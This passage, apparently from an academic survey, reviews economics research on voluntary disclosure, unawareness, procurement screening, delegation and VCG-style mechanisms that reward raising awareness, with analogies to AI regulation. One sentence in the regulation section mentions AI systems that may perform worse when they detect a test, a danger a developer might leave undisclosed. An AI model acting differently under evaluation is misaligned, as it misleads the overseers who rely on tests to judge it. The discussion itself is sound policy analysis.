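Unraveling starts with the highest numbers, as theory predicts, but stalls at 2, largely because of the receivers. In the sessions where Jin and colleagues gave no feedback, receivers who saw a blank guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by not reporting it. Senders seem to have understood this, because their estimates of the average guess were close to the truth. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they took a blank as weaker evidence of a low number than it was. Even in sessions where subjects switched roles from round to round, they did well as senders and badly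 as receivers as a group.

Paying ten times as much did not noticeably reduce the receivers' losses. When subjects saw the true number after every round, however, the average guess fell to 1.9, and in the last 15 rounds receivers hardly overestimated. Jin and colleagues point out that many real buyers don't get this kind of feedback, for instance because they rarely buy a house or a car.

Farina and Leccese's experiment is the closest to the quality-and-feature game with an aware buyer. Half of their 120 subjects played with one number and half with two. A sender with two numbers could disclose both, either or neither, and the receiver saw "No Message" in place of any number the sender withheld. Farina and Leccese expected that a blank next to a disclosed number would make receivers suspicious. Senders expected this too, predicting an average guess of 1.97 if they disclosed nothing, but 1.75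 for the missing number if they disclosed the other one. Senders with two numbers disclosed 1s and 2s 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for senders with one.

Receivers were no more suspicious in the two-number game than in the one-number game. Their average guess for a missing number was 2.58 in the two-number game and 2.25 in the one-number game, while the true averages, judging from the disclosure rates, were about 1.9 and 1.8. Senders disclosed exactly one of their two numbers in more than a third of rounds, and in 87 percent of those cases the number they hid was no higher than the one they showed. In the theory, a seller can profit from leaving out a second attribute only if the buyer is unaware of it. Evidently he can also profit when the buyer knows that the attribute exists and can see that it is missing.

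Sheth's experiment had 173 subjects at the University of Nottingham. In the competitive version, the receiver sees what both senders disclose, guesses both numbers and names the sender she prefers. That sender then has a 75 percent chance of being the one paid. Senders disclosed 2s, 3s and 4s significantly more often than without competition, and receivers earned more. But receivers' guesses about undisclosed numbers did not change significantly, so competition helped them only because they had less to guess. The experiment doesn't test whether a rival would raise a receiver's awareness, since each sender can reveal only his own number and the receiver already knows that both numbers exist.

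Senders account for some of the failure to unravel. In an earlier experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann, the receiver was a preprogrammed computer, and unraveling was still incomplete. In *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (2025), they test whether senders don't think enough steps ahead. Their four treatments combine simultaneous or essentially sequential decisions with a high or low cost of disclosure. Sequential decisions and low costs both reduce the number of steps a sender has to work through. Each led to more disclosure, and disclosure was virtually full when the two were combined.

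Some evidence points the other way. In a 1989 auction experiment, Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey found that buyers gradually learned to assume the worst. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, let sellers send vague messages to fully aware buyers and observed behaviour consistent with relatively high levels of reasoning. But Jin and colleagues note that subjects in that project also had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of qualities to a different set. The control subjects in the unawareness experiment faced the same difficulty, because they practised for 15 rounds with two kinds of good and then had a single round with four.

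### Job applications without a degree class

Students in a laboratory may not be representative of people who read disclosures for a living. Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, tested professionals by sending 12,301 fictitious applications to employers who had advertised on the British site Monster.co.uk between 2019 and 2021. Each CV either listed one of the four British degree classes (first, upper second, lower second or third) or said only that the applicant had graduated, and Lane and Zhou chose among these five versions at random.

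The fifth version drew significantly more positive responses than a third-class degree, and about as many as a degree in the middle of the range. If employers had assumed the worst about silence, they would have treated it like a third. Only a first did significantly better than silence, and only at a weak level of significance. Lane and Zhou also surveyed employers and tested CV-rating tools, and concluded that software that screens applications could not explain the result.

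British employers know that degrees have classes, so unawareness in the strict sense can't be the reason. Some may simply not have noticed that the class was missing. An inattentive employer acts like an unaware buyer until she thinks of the question. A checklist would be enough to remind her, but it wouldn't help an unaware buyer, because he wouldn't know what to put on it.

The result is also weaker evidence of naivety than the laboratory results. Laboratory experimenters know which numbers senders withheld and can show that receivers guessed too high, but nobody knows the degree class of real applicants who leave it out. If many of them have an upper second and just didn't think to mention it, the employers' lenient response could be accurate, though unravelling failed in either case.

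### How much of the failure is due to unawareness

In Li and Schipper's 2017 figures, unraveling failed in 57 percent of the pairs with aware buyers and 78 percent of the pairs with unaware ones. Taken at face value, this means almost three quarters of the failures in the unawareness treatment would have happened even with aware buyers. The theory probably explains less than the remaining quarter or so, since the 2025 version attributes the difference between the treatments to confused buyers rather than silent sellers.

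Weak inference is a well-documented cause of failed disclosure. Unawareness is another plausible cause, but nobody has clearly isolated its effect so far, and the experiments do not show that it is harmless. Feedback taught the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment to be more sceptical about a number they knew existed, but practice at interpreting silence about quality doesn't prepare a buyer for a feature she has never heard of. Unawareness might therefore account for a larger share of the remaining failures among experienced buyers.

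These experiments suggest that the hypothetical regulator has two separate problems, though only by analogy, since none of the subjects was a regulator. She may read too little into a blank answer to a question she asked, and she may not know how to respond if the developer volunteers a risk she has never heard of.

Repeating the 2017 experiment on a larger scale would be expensive. It would need about 73 pairs with the worst combination in each treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 43 and 22 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Only about a quarter of pairs draw that combination, so the experimenters would have to recruit roughly 1,200 people. Even then, they could distinguish silence from confusion only by analyzing the sellers' messages and the buyers' purchases separately.

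A better design would study the two sides one at a time. On the buyers' side, a computer could replay messages from earlier human sellers, much as Jin and colleagues did in their high-stakes task. Every buyer would see the same message, "the quality is 2", but they would differ in what they knew:

- Some would never have heard of the feature.
- Some would know about it and have practised with it.
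- Some would also have read an explanation of why a seller with feature b would have mentioned it.

If the second group bought less than the first, awareness alone would have made them more sceptical. If only the third group bought less, the problem would be weak inference, and telling buyers about the feature would not be enough to make them sceptical.

To detect confusion, an experiment needs a separate comparison between buyers who first hear of the feature from the seller and buyers who first hear of it from the experimenter, equally late and on an identical screen. If both groups make the same mistakes, the cause is the novelty of the feature rather than anything they inferred from the seller's decision to mention it.

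The experimenters could ask each seller how many units he expects to sell after each possible message, as Farina and Leccese asked their senders to predict guesses. Some sellers with the worst combination will mention the feature to an unaware buyer. Their answers would help the experimenters distinguish sellers who are honest even though they expect to lose money from those who expect it to make no difference because they haven't understood what the buyer doesn't know.

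## Procurement and delegation: when an agent reveals possibilities the principal has missed

In the disclosure games so far, the receiver could only decide how much to buy at a fixed price. Often the less aware party also sets the terms. A government that orders a new kind of weapon writes the contract, although the contractor knows much more about what could make the weapon expensive. Economists call the party who sets the terms the principal and the better-informed party who responds the agent. The agent must consider how anything he reveals will change the contract he is offered.

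### A buyer who has not thought of every cost

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who wants some quantity of a good from a single contractor. He knows his cost per unit, which economists call his type. She doesn't know it, and she is aware of only some of the costs he might have. He is aware of all of them, whatever his own cost is, and he knows which ones she has missed. The game has three steps:

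1. The contractor can tell the buyer that further costs are possible. He cannot prove what his own cost is.
2. She revises her beliefs and offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a total payment.
3. He picks a contract or walks away.

A principal who overlooks a possible cost has usually overlooked the event that would cause it. Someone having a house remodeled may know that wages vary but never have wondered what is behind the walls. Once the builder mentions the walls, she can work out for herself which higher costs are possible.

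### Why some contractors earn more than their costs

This example simplifies the model by letting quantities and payments take any value. The buyer's marginal value is 10 − q, so each extra unit is worth less to her than the last. She is aware of two possible costs, 1 and 2, and thinks them equally likely.

If the principal could observe the contractor's unit cost, she would buy until the last unit was worth what it cost to make, which is 9 units at cost 1 or 8 units at cost 2, and pay just enough to cover his costs. Because she can't observe it, a contractor with cost 1 could take the contract meant for cost 2, deliver 8 units for 16, and keep 8. To make him choose the 9-unit contract, she has to let him earn at least 8 from it, and this extra payoff is called his information rent.

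His rent depends on how many units the *other* contract contains, because he saves 1 on each of them. The buyer therefore shrinks that contract. She loses a little value if the contractor turns out to have cost 2, but pays less rent if he turns out to have cost 1. The best compromise satisfies

10 − q₂ = 2 + p₁/p₂

where q₂ is the quantity for cost 2, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two costs. With equal probabilities, q₂ is 7. She offers 7 units for 14 or 9 units for 16. A contractor with cost 1 earns 7 and one with cost 2 earns nothing. A contractor with cost 3, which she has never thought of, would lose money on either contract and walks away.

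Now suppose the contractor tells her that a cost of 3 is possible, and she comes to regard all three costs as equally likely. The same reasoning gives

10 − q₃ = 3 + (p₁ + p₂)/p₃

so q₃ is 5. The table shows what each contractor delivers and earns, depending on which costs the buyer is aware of.

| Contractor's cost | She knows 1 and 2 | She knows 2 and 3 | She knows all three |
|---|---|---|---|
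| **1** | 9 units, earns 7 | 8 units, earns 14 | 9 units, earns 12 |
| **2** | 7 units, earns 0 | 8 units, earns 6 | 7 units, earns 5 |
| **3** | walks away | 6 units, earns 0 | 5 units, earns 0 |

A contractor's rent is the sum of the quantities meant for contractors with higher costs. When the buyer adds a contract for 5 units at cost 3, the rents at costs 1 and 2 each rise by 5, to 12 and 5 respectively, although those contractors deliver the same quantities as before. They gain because the possibility of an even more expensive contractor makes them look better by comparison.

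The buyer gains on average too, because she can now deal with a contractor who would have turned down her offer. If all three costs really are equally likely, her expected payoff rises from about 21.7 to 25.8. But if the contractor has one of the costs she already knew about, hearing about the third leaves her 5 worse off.

In the illustration, a contractor with cost 3 only breaks even, so he has no strict incentive to speak. In Francetich and Schipper's model, contractors do have one. Quantities and payments are whole numbers while costs are numbers like 2.99, so rounding leaves every contractor a small profit on each unit.

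### What the buyer infers from being told

The quantity for cost 2 stayed at 7 because q₂ depends only on the ratio p₁/p₂, which reverse Bayesianism keeps fixed. The buyer still considered costs 1 and 2 equally likely after she heard about cost 3. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the new cost. If she gave it one fifth instead of one third, q₃ would be 3, and the contractors with costs 1 and 2 would earn 10 and 3, respectively. At one eighth or less, she would buy nothing at cost 3, and nobody would gain from having mentioned it.

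An obvious objection to using the rule here is that the buyer heard about cost 3 from a contractor with an interest in what she does next, so his choice to speak may be evidence about his own cost. If a contractor with cost 1 would never have mentioned cost 3, she should now rule out cost 1, and the old ratio no longer matters. Francetich and Schipper accept this and apply the rule only to types that she cannot rule out. They don't regard this as a real restriction, because even for a single decision maker the rule covers only events with positive probability. That seems right to me, but the analysis then depends mostly on which types she can rule out.

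They do this with a version of prudent rationalizability. It also requires the buyer's beliefs about costs to have a single peak, and doesn't let her dismiss the most extreme cost she has just heard of. With three possible costs, the reasoning goes as follows:

- A contractor with cost 3 speaks, because otherwise he gets no acceptable contract.
- A contractor with cost 2 earns next to nothing if he keeps quiet, and gains from any menu that caters for cost 3. He speaks too.
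- The buyer works this out, so she allows for at least costs 2 and 3 after hearing the message. A contractor with cost 1 then gains by speaking even if she has ruled him out. In the illustration, he could take the 8 units that she would offer at cost 2 and earn 14, compared with 7 if he had kept quiet.
- The buyer concludes that every contractor would have spoken. The message has made her aware of a new cost, but it tells her nothing about which cost this contractor has.

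The last step depends on every contractor being aware of every cost. In practice, a builder may be more likely to know about an expensive problem if he has it himself, and then mentioning it would partly reveal that he has it. Francetich and Schipper exclude this possibility to isolate what the buyer can infer from the contractor's incentives alone.

### Why the result can fail with more types

An earlier draft, *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2023), concluded that all types would make the buyer fully aware if she was unaware only of things that increase costs. The 2025 version proves this for three types. For more than three, it proves only that the contractors whose own costs she has missed will raise her awareness.

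The counterexample has five possible costs, from 0.99 to 4.99, and the buyer is aware of all but the highest. She initially assigns probabilities of 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent to the other four. (The paper prints the first as 0.5, but the calculation uses 0.05.) If nobody tells her about the highest cost, she offers contracts for 98, 95, 93 and 90 units, and the lowest-cost contractor earns about 1 for each unit in the other three contracts, or 278.98 with rounding.

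If he mentions the cost of 4.99, she may infer that only a fairly expensive contractor would mention it. Suppose she concludes that his cost is either 3.99 or 4.99, and almost certainly 3.99. She then offers 92 units at cost 3.99 and a single unit at cost 4.99. Because she no longer offers a contract meant for the cheapest contractor, he takes the one for 92 units and earns about 3 on each, or 277.92 in all, which is slightly less than he would have earned by keeping quiet.

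The loss is less than half a percent and arises only if the buyer still considers the newly revealed cost very unlikely. But the example shows where the three-type argument fails. A cheap contractor who expects her to believe that cheap contractors keep quiet may keep quiet for that reason. With three types, we could eventually rule out that belief because the contractor in the middle had nothing to lose by speaking. With five, several of the types she already knows earn substantial rents from her original menu and could lose them by speaking.

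### Costs lower than she imagined

Now suppose the buyer is aware of costs 2 and 3 but has never thought of cost 1. She offers 8 units for 22 or 6 units for 18. A contractor with cost 1 who says nothing takes the 8 units and earns 14. If he told her that a cost of 1 was possible, and she then treated all three costs as equally likely, he would earn only 12. To limit the rent a low-cost contractor can collect, she would reduce the quantities in the contracts for costs 2 and 3. A contractor with cost 2 would then earn 5 instead of 6, and one with cost 3 would deliver fewer units and still earn nothing.

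Even the 12 is too high. If the other two types would have stayed silent, the buyer can infer that the contractor who told her has a cost of 1. She would therefore offer him 9 for 9 units, which leaves him no profit. Francetich and Schipper prove that, with any number of types, no contractor makes the buyer aware of lower costs when those are the only costs she is unaware of.

Their summary is "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld". This is consistent with the quality-and-feature game, in which only the bad news stayed hidden, because in both cases the better-informed party raises whatever possibility improves his own terms. A seller gets better terms when his product looks good, while a contractor gets them when the job looks expensive.

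The buyer is also more likely to notice that she has missed a high cost than a low one. If a contractor with cost 3 kept quiet and refused both contracts, his refusal would surprise her, because no contractor she can imagine would refuse both. But a contractor with cost 1 takes 8 units for 22, as one with cost 2 would, so she could repeat the purchase for years without seeing anything that contradicted her beliefs. This is an inference from the illustration, since Francetich and Schipper's game ends after one purchase, but it matches the self-confirming equilibria described earlier.

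Once the contractor has told her about one new cost, the buyer may suspect that he has left out others. Francetich and Schipper note that in their model she can't act on this suspicion, since she can't consult anybody else. They add that regulators and chief executives often have to justify their decisions by saying what they took into account, and that legislators don't like requests for money for unspecified purposes.

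### Delegation: hiding the moderate options

Many principals control an agent by limiting what he may do instead of by adjusting what they pay him. A company might give its procurement manager a list of approved products and let him choose among them, because he knows best what each task requires. But he also has preferences of his own, which may differ from the company's.

In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study an agent who always wants a higher action than the principal does. The agent first decides which available actions to tell the principal about. She then lists the actions she permits, but she can list only those she can name. Finally, he learns the circumstances and picks an action from the list. Because he speaks before he knows the circumstances, she cannot infer anything about them from what he reveals, so the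 inference problem from the procurement model doesn't arise.

In the simplest case, the circumstances are a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent's ideal action equals that number. Suppose the principal's ideal is always 0.1 lower, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and their own ideal.

If the principal is aware of every action, she permits everything up to 0.8. Below this cap, she tolerates the agent's small bias because he knows the circumstances and she doesn't. When he would like to go above the cap, his ideal action averages 0.9 and hers averages 0.8, so she sets the cap at 0.8.

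If the principal is unaware of the actions around 0.8, the agent does best to reveal every action except those between about 0.72 and 0.88. She then has to decide whether to stop at 0.72 or permit 0.88 as well. She is willing to permit 0.88 because both are equally far from the 0.8 she would have chosen. (Auster and Pavoni assume that she resolves ties in his favour. He could otherwise secure her agreement by revealing an action very slightly closer to 0.8.) He gives up some flexibility inside the gap, but being slightly off his ideal lowers his payoff very little, and he gets a higher action whenever he wants one most.

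By the formulas, the agent's expected loss in this example falls by about two thirds, while the principal's rises by about 10 percent. That increase cancels roughly two thirds of what she gains from imposing a cap instead of letting him choose freely.

The agent therefore reveals the relatively extreme options and hides the moderate ones. A procurement manager might propose a basic model and a luxury model for approval without mentioning the one in between. Knowing about the right option protects the principal. If she already knows of the action at 0.8, the agent gains nothing by hiding others and reveals everything. If the nearest one she knows of is 0.85, he can hide only the range from 0.75 to 0.85. Knowing about many extreme actions would not protect her in the same way.

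A principal can think of 0.7 and 0.9 but not of 0.8 because the numbers are the modelers' way of ordering the options, and a manager can easily know about two products without having heard of a third that lies between them. But where the options are themselves quantities, such as speeds or doses, she could permit "anything up to 0.8", and the agent would gain nothing by staying silent. Auster and Pavoni make the related point that a principal who can describe every action, and is unsure only which are available, would permit a whole range without gaps, whatever the agent told her.

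### Lists of what is allowed, and later additions

When the principal is unaware of some actions, it matters a great deal whether she lists what she permits or what she forbids. The two would be equivalent if she were fully aware. If she lists only what she forbids, the agent may take any action she has never heard of, and he has no reason to tell her about these actions, since she could only respond by forbidding more. A list of permitted actions gives him a reason to reveal those he wants to use.

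A principal who suspects that her list is incomplete could also let the agent propose additions once he knows the circumstances. Auster and Pavoni find that, for any given level of awareness, this helps her on average because he can ask for the moderate options when he needs them, although she still misreads some of his proposals.

Suppose that in the running example the principal is unaware of everything between 0.7 and 0.9, and has permitted all the actions up to 0.7, plus 0.9. The agent's ideal is 0.72, and he proposes it. She infers only that he prefers it to every permitted action, which would be true if his ideal were anywhere between 0.71 and 0.81, so she expects to gain by agreeing and does so. She would have been better off refusing, because he would have fallen back on 0.7, which is closer to her own ideal of 0.62. A fully aware principal would have asked why he proposed 0.72 and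 not 0.75 or 0.78, but she can't ask this because she is still unaware of those actions.

Being able to propose additions later also gives the agent a reason to reveal less at the start. Whether the principal gains overall from allowing additions depends on how much she already knows. In the example, she gains if she is initially aware of some action within about 0.12 of the ideal cap. Otherwise, she does better to rule out additions.

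Some field evidence is consistent with the model's predictions. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that advisers offered the less knowledgeable ones fewer products, which the investors perceived as more extreme. However, the data are self-reported and can't show that the advisers were hiding moderate products. The advisers may have had other reasons for offering these clients fewer products.

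### Delegating more because one foresees less

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao 2021) models a principal who knows every action but is unaware of some circumstances. An investor delegates to a financial expert who is less cautious than she is. The economic environment is a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (risky), and a higher action means a more defensive investment. The investor's ideal action exceeds the expert's by b. She foresees only environments between θ₁ and θ₂, but the expert can make her aware of others before she decides which actions to permit.

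The investor wants to stop the expert from being too aggressive, so she forbids the actions within a distance Δ of θ₁, where

Δ = min{2b, (θ₂ − θ₁)/2 + b}

She also permits all the actions below that range, which are even more aggressive, because she can't imagine an environment in which he would want to use them. She forbids fewer actions when she foresees a narrower range of environments.

For example, let b be 0.1 and suppose the investor foresees only environments between 0.6 and 0.7. She forbids the actions between 0.45 and 0.75 and permits everything below 0.45. If the environment turns out to be 0.1, the expert takes the aggressive action he likes best. A fully aware investor would have required him to choose an action of at least 0.2.

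In this case, the expert prefers to say nothing. His expected loss is about 16 percent lower than if he had told her about every environment, while hers is about 40 percent higher. When he is silent, she forbids more of the actions he might want, a range of 0.3 instead of the 0.2 she forbids when fully aware. He still gains because the forbidden range now lies in the middle, so he can always find a permitted action on one side or the other.

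With an investor who foresees a wide enough range of environments, the expert does best to reveal them all. Depending on what she already knows, he may also reveal only some of them, and these are always safer environments, never riskier ones. (According to Lei and Zhao's formula, an expert facing an investor whose range starts at 0.6 stays silent until that range is 0.2 wide. Calculating his expected loss directly from the payoffs gives a width of about 0.12. The pattern is the same, but he has less scope for silence.)

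The expert's silence also depends on the investor's habit of permitting actions she thinks he won't use. Lei and Zhao show that if a suspicious investor refuses to permit those actions, the expert has a stronger reason to tell her about safe environments, because he needs her to see why he might want them permitted. If neither party permits or reveals more than necessary, he reveals everything whenever b is below about 0.31. In this model, permitting only what one can see a reason for seems to be a good defence for somebody who may be missing something.

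### When the contract writer is the one who knows more

Most economic work on contracts and unawareness studies the opposite situation, in which the party who writes the contract is more aware. von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, consider a principal whose agent may be unaware of some of his own possible actions. If she mentions them, he can choose a better action, but she also has to design his pay so that he doesn't choose a worse one. She can therefore do better by leaving the contract incomplete and the agent unaware.

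In Sarah Auster's 2013 model, the agent has not foreseen some outcomes that would be informative about his effort. Including them in the contract would help the principal motivate him, but the principal could then no longer exploit his unawareness of them. Emel Filiz-Ozbay (2012) shows that an insurer may mention some contingencies in a policy and omit others.

The less aware party has some protection because she can examine the offer. In *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013), an employee asks whether the contract is the one her employer should have offered, given everything she is aware of. If it isn't, the employer may have made a mistake, or the contract may be a trap that relies on something she has missed, such as a poor retirement plan. Suppose, for illustration, that she would gain 10 from a mistake and lose 15 in a trap. She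 should refuse if she thinks the probability of a trap is above 40 percent. She can also spend time and effort finding out which it is.

The buyer who has never thought of a cost of 1 has no such warning, because she wrote the menu herself and the contractor's choice from it looks normal.

### From contractors to regulated firms

Economists have long applied this kind of screening model to regulation. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson used one to analyze how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator doesn't know. None of the models in this section concerns AI, so what follows is an analogy.

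Suppose the regulator wants safety testing from a developer and offers something in return, such as public funding. She assumes that a unit of testing costs 1 or 2. The developer gains by telling her that it may cost 3, perhaps because the tests require scarce hardware, even if its own cost is 1. It has no such reason to mention a new method that lowers the cost. On a cautious reading, a firm benefits from revealing a possible cost of compliance only when it is higher than the regulator assumed.

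The principal should still listen to the developer's warning about high costs, since it may be true and may allow her to deal with developers who would otherwise drop out. But she should not treat it as evidence about this developer's own costs. To learn about cheaper methods, she would do better to ask someone who gains from telling her, such as a company that sells them. Economists have also designed procedures that reward agents for pointing out possibilities the principal has missed.

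The delegation models also suggest that a rule listing only the prohibited uses of a system gives a developer no reason to mention a use the regulator hasn't thought of. A rule listing the permitted uses would give it a reason, but the regulator should expect the developer to propose the uses that suit it and leave out more moderate alternatives.

The analogy with AI regulation is weakest for harm to third parties, where the stakes are highest. In all of these models, the contract affects only the buyer, who bears the consequences of buying too little, and the contractor, who bears his own costs. The harm from an AI system may fall mainly on people who are neither the regulator nor the developer, and the developer's costs need not reflect it.

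The buyer's unawareness is also limited to the contractor's costs. She already knows what each unit is worth to her, and hearing about cost 3 doesn't change that. A regulator who has missed a danger, however, is wrong about how much testing she needs. If the developer told her that systems may perform worse when they detect a test, she would probably demand more testing, at the developer's expense. So although a contractor may share bad news about costs, we shouldn't expect a developer to share bad news about dangers for the same reason. The developer is more like the seller who says "the quality is 2" and leaves out the feature.

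## Mechanisms that reward raising awareness

The buyer in the previous section could only offer a menu of contracts, so the contractor told her about new possibilities only when that improved his terms. She might instead promise, before anyone speaks, to reward whoever makes her aware of something new. Designing such a reward is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome. It is difficult because the buyer has to write the rules without knowing what she might hear.

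### A second-price auction

Three people value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The top bidder pays 7 and can't reduce that by bidding less, because her bid affects only whether she wins. The person who values the painting at 7 could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10.

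The price of 7 is also what the winner costs the others by taking part, since without her the painting would have gone to someone who values it at 7. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists, applies this idea to any collective decision. All the participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total. In the best-known version, which is Clarke's, each participant then receives

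(value of the chosen outcome to the others) − (value of the outcome the others would have chosen without her)

This amount is never positive, so it is a payment by her. For the top bidder it is 0 − 7 = −7, so she pays 7. Honesty is again a dominant strategy, and the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is worth more to the participants in total.

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, show that a second-price auction can give the object to the wrong bidder when one bidder is unaware of something relevant to its value. Bidder 1 values the object at 2. Bidder 2 thinks it is worth 1 to her, but she would value it at 3 if she were aware of a possibility that only bidder 1 has thought of. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins, pays 1 and gains 1, although the object is worth more to bidder 2. If he told her about the possibility, she would bid 3 and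 win, and he would gain nothing, so the auction gives him no incentive to tell her even though it gives him an incentive to bid his true value.

### Reporting, pooling and elaborating

Pram and Schipper replace the single round of bids with a conversation through a mediator. Each participant first reports a value or cost, with a description of whatever it depends on. The mediator combines everything the descriptions mention into one list, the group's pooled awareness, and announces it to everyone. Each participant must then elaborate by restating her report in terms that cover at least everything on the list. She can't change what she has already said, but she may add things she held back. The mediator pools the reports again, and this continues until nobody adds anything.

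In their example, two sellers bid for a project whose cost depends on three items, a, b and c. Seller 1 has thought of a and b, and seller 2 has thought of b and c.

| | Seller 1, first report | Seller 2, first report | Seller 1, elaborated | Seller 2, elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item a** | 23 | | 23 | 19 |
| **Item b** | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| **Item c** | | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| **Total** | 64 | 67 | 80 | 86 |

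The pooled list has all three items, more than either seller had thought of. If everyone is truthful, the process takes at most three stages: the first reports, the elaborations, and a last round in which everyone repeats the same thing.

### What the sole discoverer receives

After the last round, the designer picks the efficient outcome and makes the usual VCG payments, based on the final reports. She also gives a reward to the first participant to report everything on the final list, and the other participants share its cost equally. There is no reward if participants tie for first by reporting the whole list at the same stage, or if nobody reported it before the mediator announced it.

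The size of the reward has to make up for what the participant may lose by speaking. Write V(ℓ) for his payoff from the ordinary VCG mechanism when everyone has awareness level ℓ. The reward m is zero at the lowest level, and for any higher level it is

m(ℓ) = max {0, m(ℓ′) + V(ℓ′) − V(ℓ)}

where the maximum covers every poorer level ℓ′ and all the values that the participants might have at the two levels. He therefore receives the most that raising awareness could have cost him, which may exceed what it did cost him.

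In an April 2025 draft, Pram and Schipper apply this to the failed auction. Bidder 1 could have made at most 1 by keeping quiet, and may make nothing once bidder 2 understands the situation, so the reward is 1. He speaks, she wins, and he ends up with the same payoff as before. She pays 2 for the object and 1 to him, which is exactly what the object is worth to her. (The draft prints her total as 2, but its own rule makes her pay for the reward as well.)

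Pram and Schipper show that it would not work to pay a bidder the increase in total value that his information brings about. Suppose bidder 1 values an object at 3, while bidder 2 thinks it worthless but would value it at 2 if she knew more. If bidder 1 is silent, he gets the object free. If he shares what he knows, he still gets it but has to pay 2. Total value is the same either way, so he would receive no reward for speaking and keeps quiet.

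Participants who know the same thing each have a reason to report it, even though they cannot all be the sole discoverer. If one stays silent, another may collect the reward, and the silent participant then has to contribute to it.

### Promising efficiency without knowing the outcomes

A designer normally announces in advance which outcome will follow from which reports. An unaware designer can't do this, because she can't name some of the outcomes or imagine some of the reports. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, have her commit to a property of the outcome instead. She promises to choose whatever has the highest total value, given everything revealed by the end, and to calculate the payments by the formula. By then, everyone can understand what the promise refers to, and the April draft suggests that a court could check whether she kept it.

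Even so, the mechanism's success is surprising, because Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficient mechanisms are generally impossible when one person's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. Awareness has this effect, since what bidder 1 reports changes bidder 2's value from 1 to 3. But while people can misreport ordinary information in either direction, they can only understate their awareness. A bidder can hide that he has thought of item c, but he can't report it if he hasn't. A reward that rises steeply enough with reported awareness is therefore sufficient to make him report truthfully.

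Pram and Schipper prove that truthful reporting and elaboration are best for every participant at every stage, whatever the others do. The proof considers only what she can conceive of others doing at that stage, so it assumes that she never expects anyone to know something she doesn't. This matters for the reward. Each seller in the example believes that his own list is complete and that nobody else can add to it. A seller who suspected that his rival had thought of something else would do better to hold back item a, wait for the mediator to announce b and c, and then add it. He would be the first with the complete list and would collect the reward, whereas by speaking at once he gets nothing extra. (This is an inference from the payment rule, not a result that Pram and Schipper state.)

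### Budgets and second thoughts

The reward moves money from some participants to others, so it doesn't change the total that the designer pays or collects. With Clarke's version of the payments, the mechanism never runs a deficit. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies don't excuse budget overruns. Avoiding a deficit also makes the designer's promise more credible, since participants might otherwise doubt that she would pay sums she couldn't foresee.

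It is harder to guarantee that no one ends up worse off by taking part. Suppose bidder 1 thinks an object is worth 1 to her and 3 to bidder 2. She expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Then bidder 2 raises a possibility that makes the object worth 2 to her and only 1 to him. She wins, pays 1 for the object, and owes him a reward of 2, so she is worse off by 1 than if she had not taken part.

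If nobody places a negative value on any outcome, everybody is willing to join based on what they can foresee. But someone who suspects she hasn't thought of everything might refuse, for fear of having to pay another participant for telling her what she missed. Pram and Schipper acknowledge this and leave the general case to future work. They compare the commitment to enlisting in an army, where recruits also sign up for experiences they can't anticipate and the penalties for leaving are severe.

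For procurement they do have a solution, which is to make the buyer pay for everything.

### An auction for an unfinished design

Many economists and officials believe that auctions suit standard goods but complex projects need negotiation, because bidders in an auction have no reason to share their expertise. In 2024, three US agencies including the Department of Defense proposed to forbid reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, for complex design and construction services. Pram and Schipper's version of the reverse auction adds the rounds of elaboration. The buyer then gives the project to the seller with the lowest final cost and pays him the second-lowest cost. If one seller alone was first to reach the final list, the buyer also pays him a reward, whether or not he wins.

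With the costs in the table, seller 1 wins at a price of 86 and makes a profit of 6. In an ordinary auction he would have bid 64, won at 67, and then found that the job cost him 80. Neither seller gets a reward here, because neither had thought of all three items.

In an example with a reward, a different project would cost 80 for seller 1 and 86 for seller 2, and the buyer values it at 100. Only seller 1 knows of a new method, which would not help him but would reduce seller 2's cost to 74. In an ordinary auction, he keeps quiet, wins at a price of 86 and makes a profit of 6. Under the new rules, his reward for disclosing the method depends on the most he could ever have made by keeping quiet, which is 20 if costs without the method could be anything from 70 to 90. He discloses the method, seller 2 wins at a price of 80, and the buyer pays 100 in total, including 20 to seller 1.

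The project now costs 6 less to carry out, but the buyer pays 14 more than before and gains nothing from it. Pram and Schipper prove that no seller regrets taking part, even after learning something new, but they don't prove this for the buyer. The reward would be smaller if she assumed a narrower range of possible costs, but they point out that the incentive can then fail if the true range is wider. In this illustration, no reward would leave her better off, because the price falls by 6 and seller 1 needs at least 6 to reveal what it knows. She would benefit more from a discovery that made the project more valuable to her.

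The formula also adds up rewards across levels of awareness. If seller 1 alone knew of two separate methods, and could have made up to 20 at each lower level, his reward would be 40. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a separate discovery.

### Getting paid to mention life on Mars

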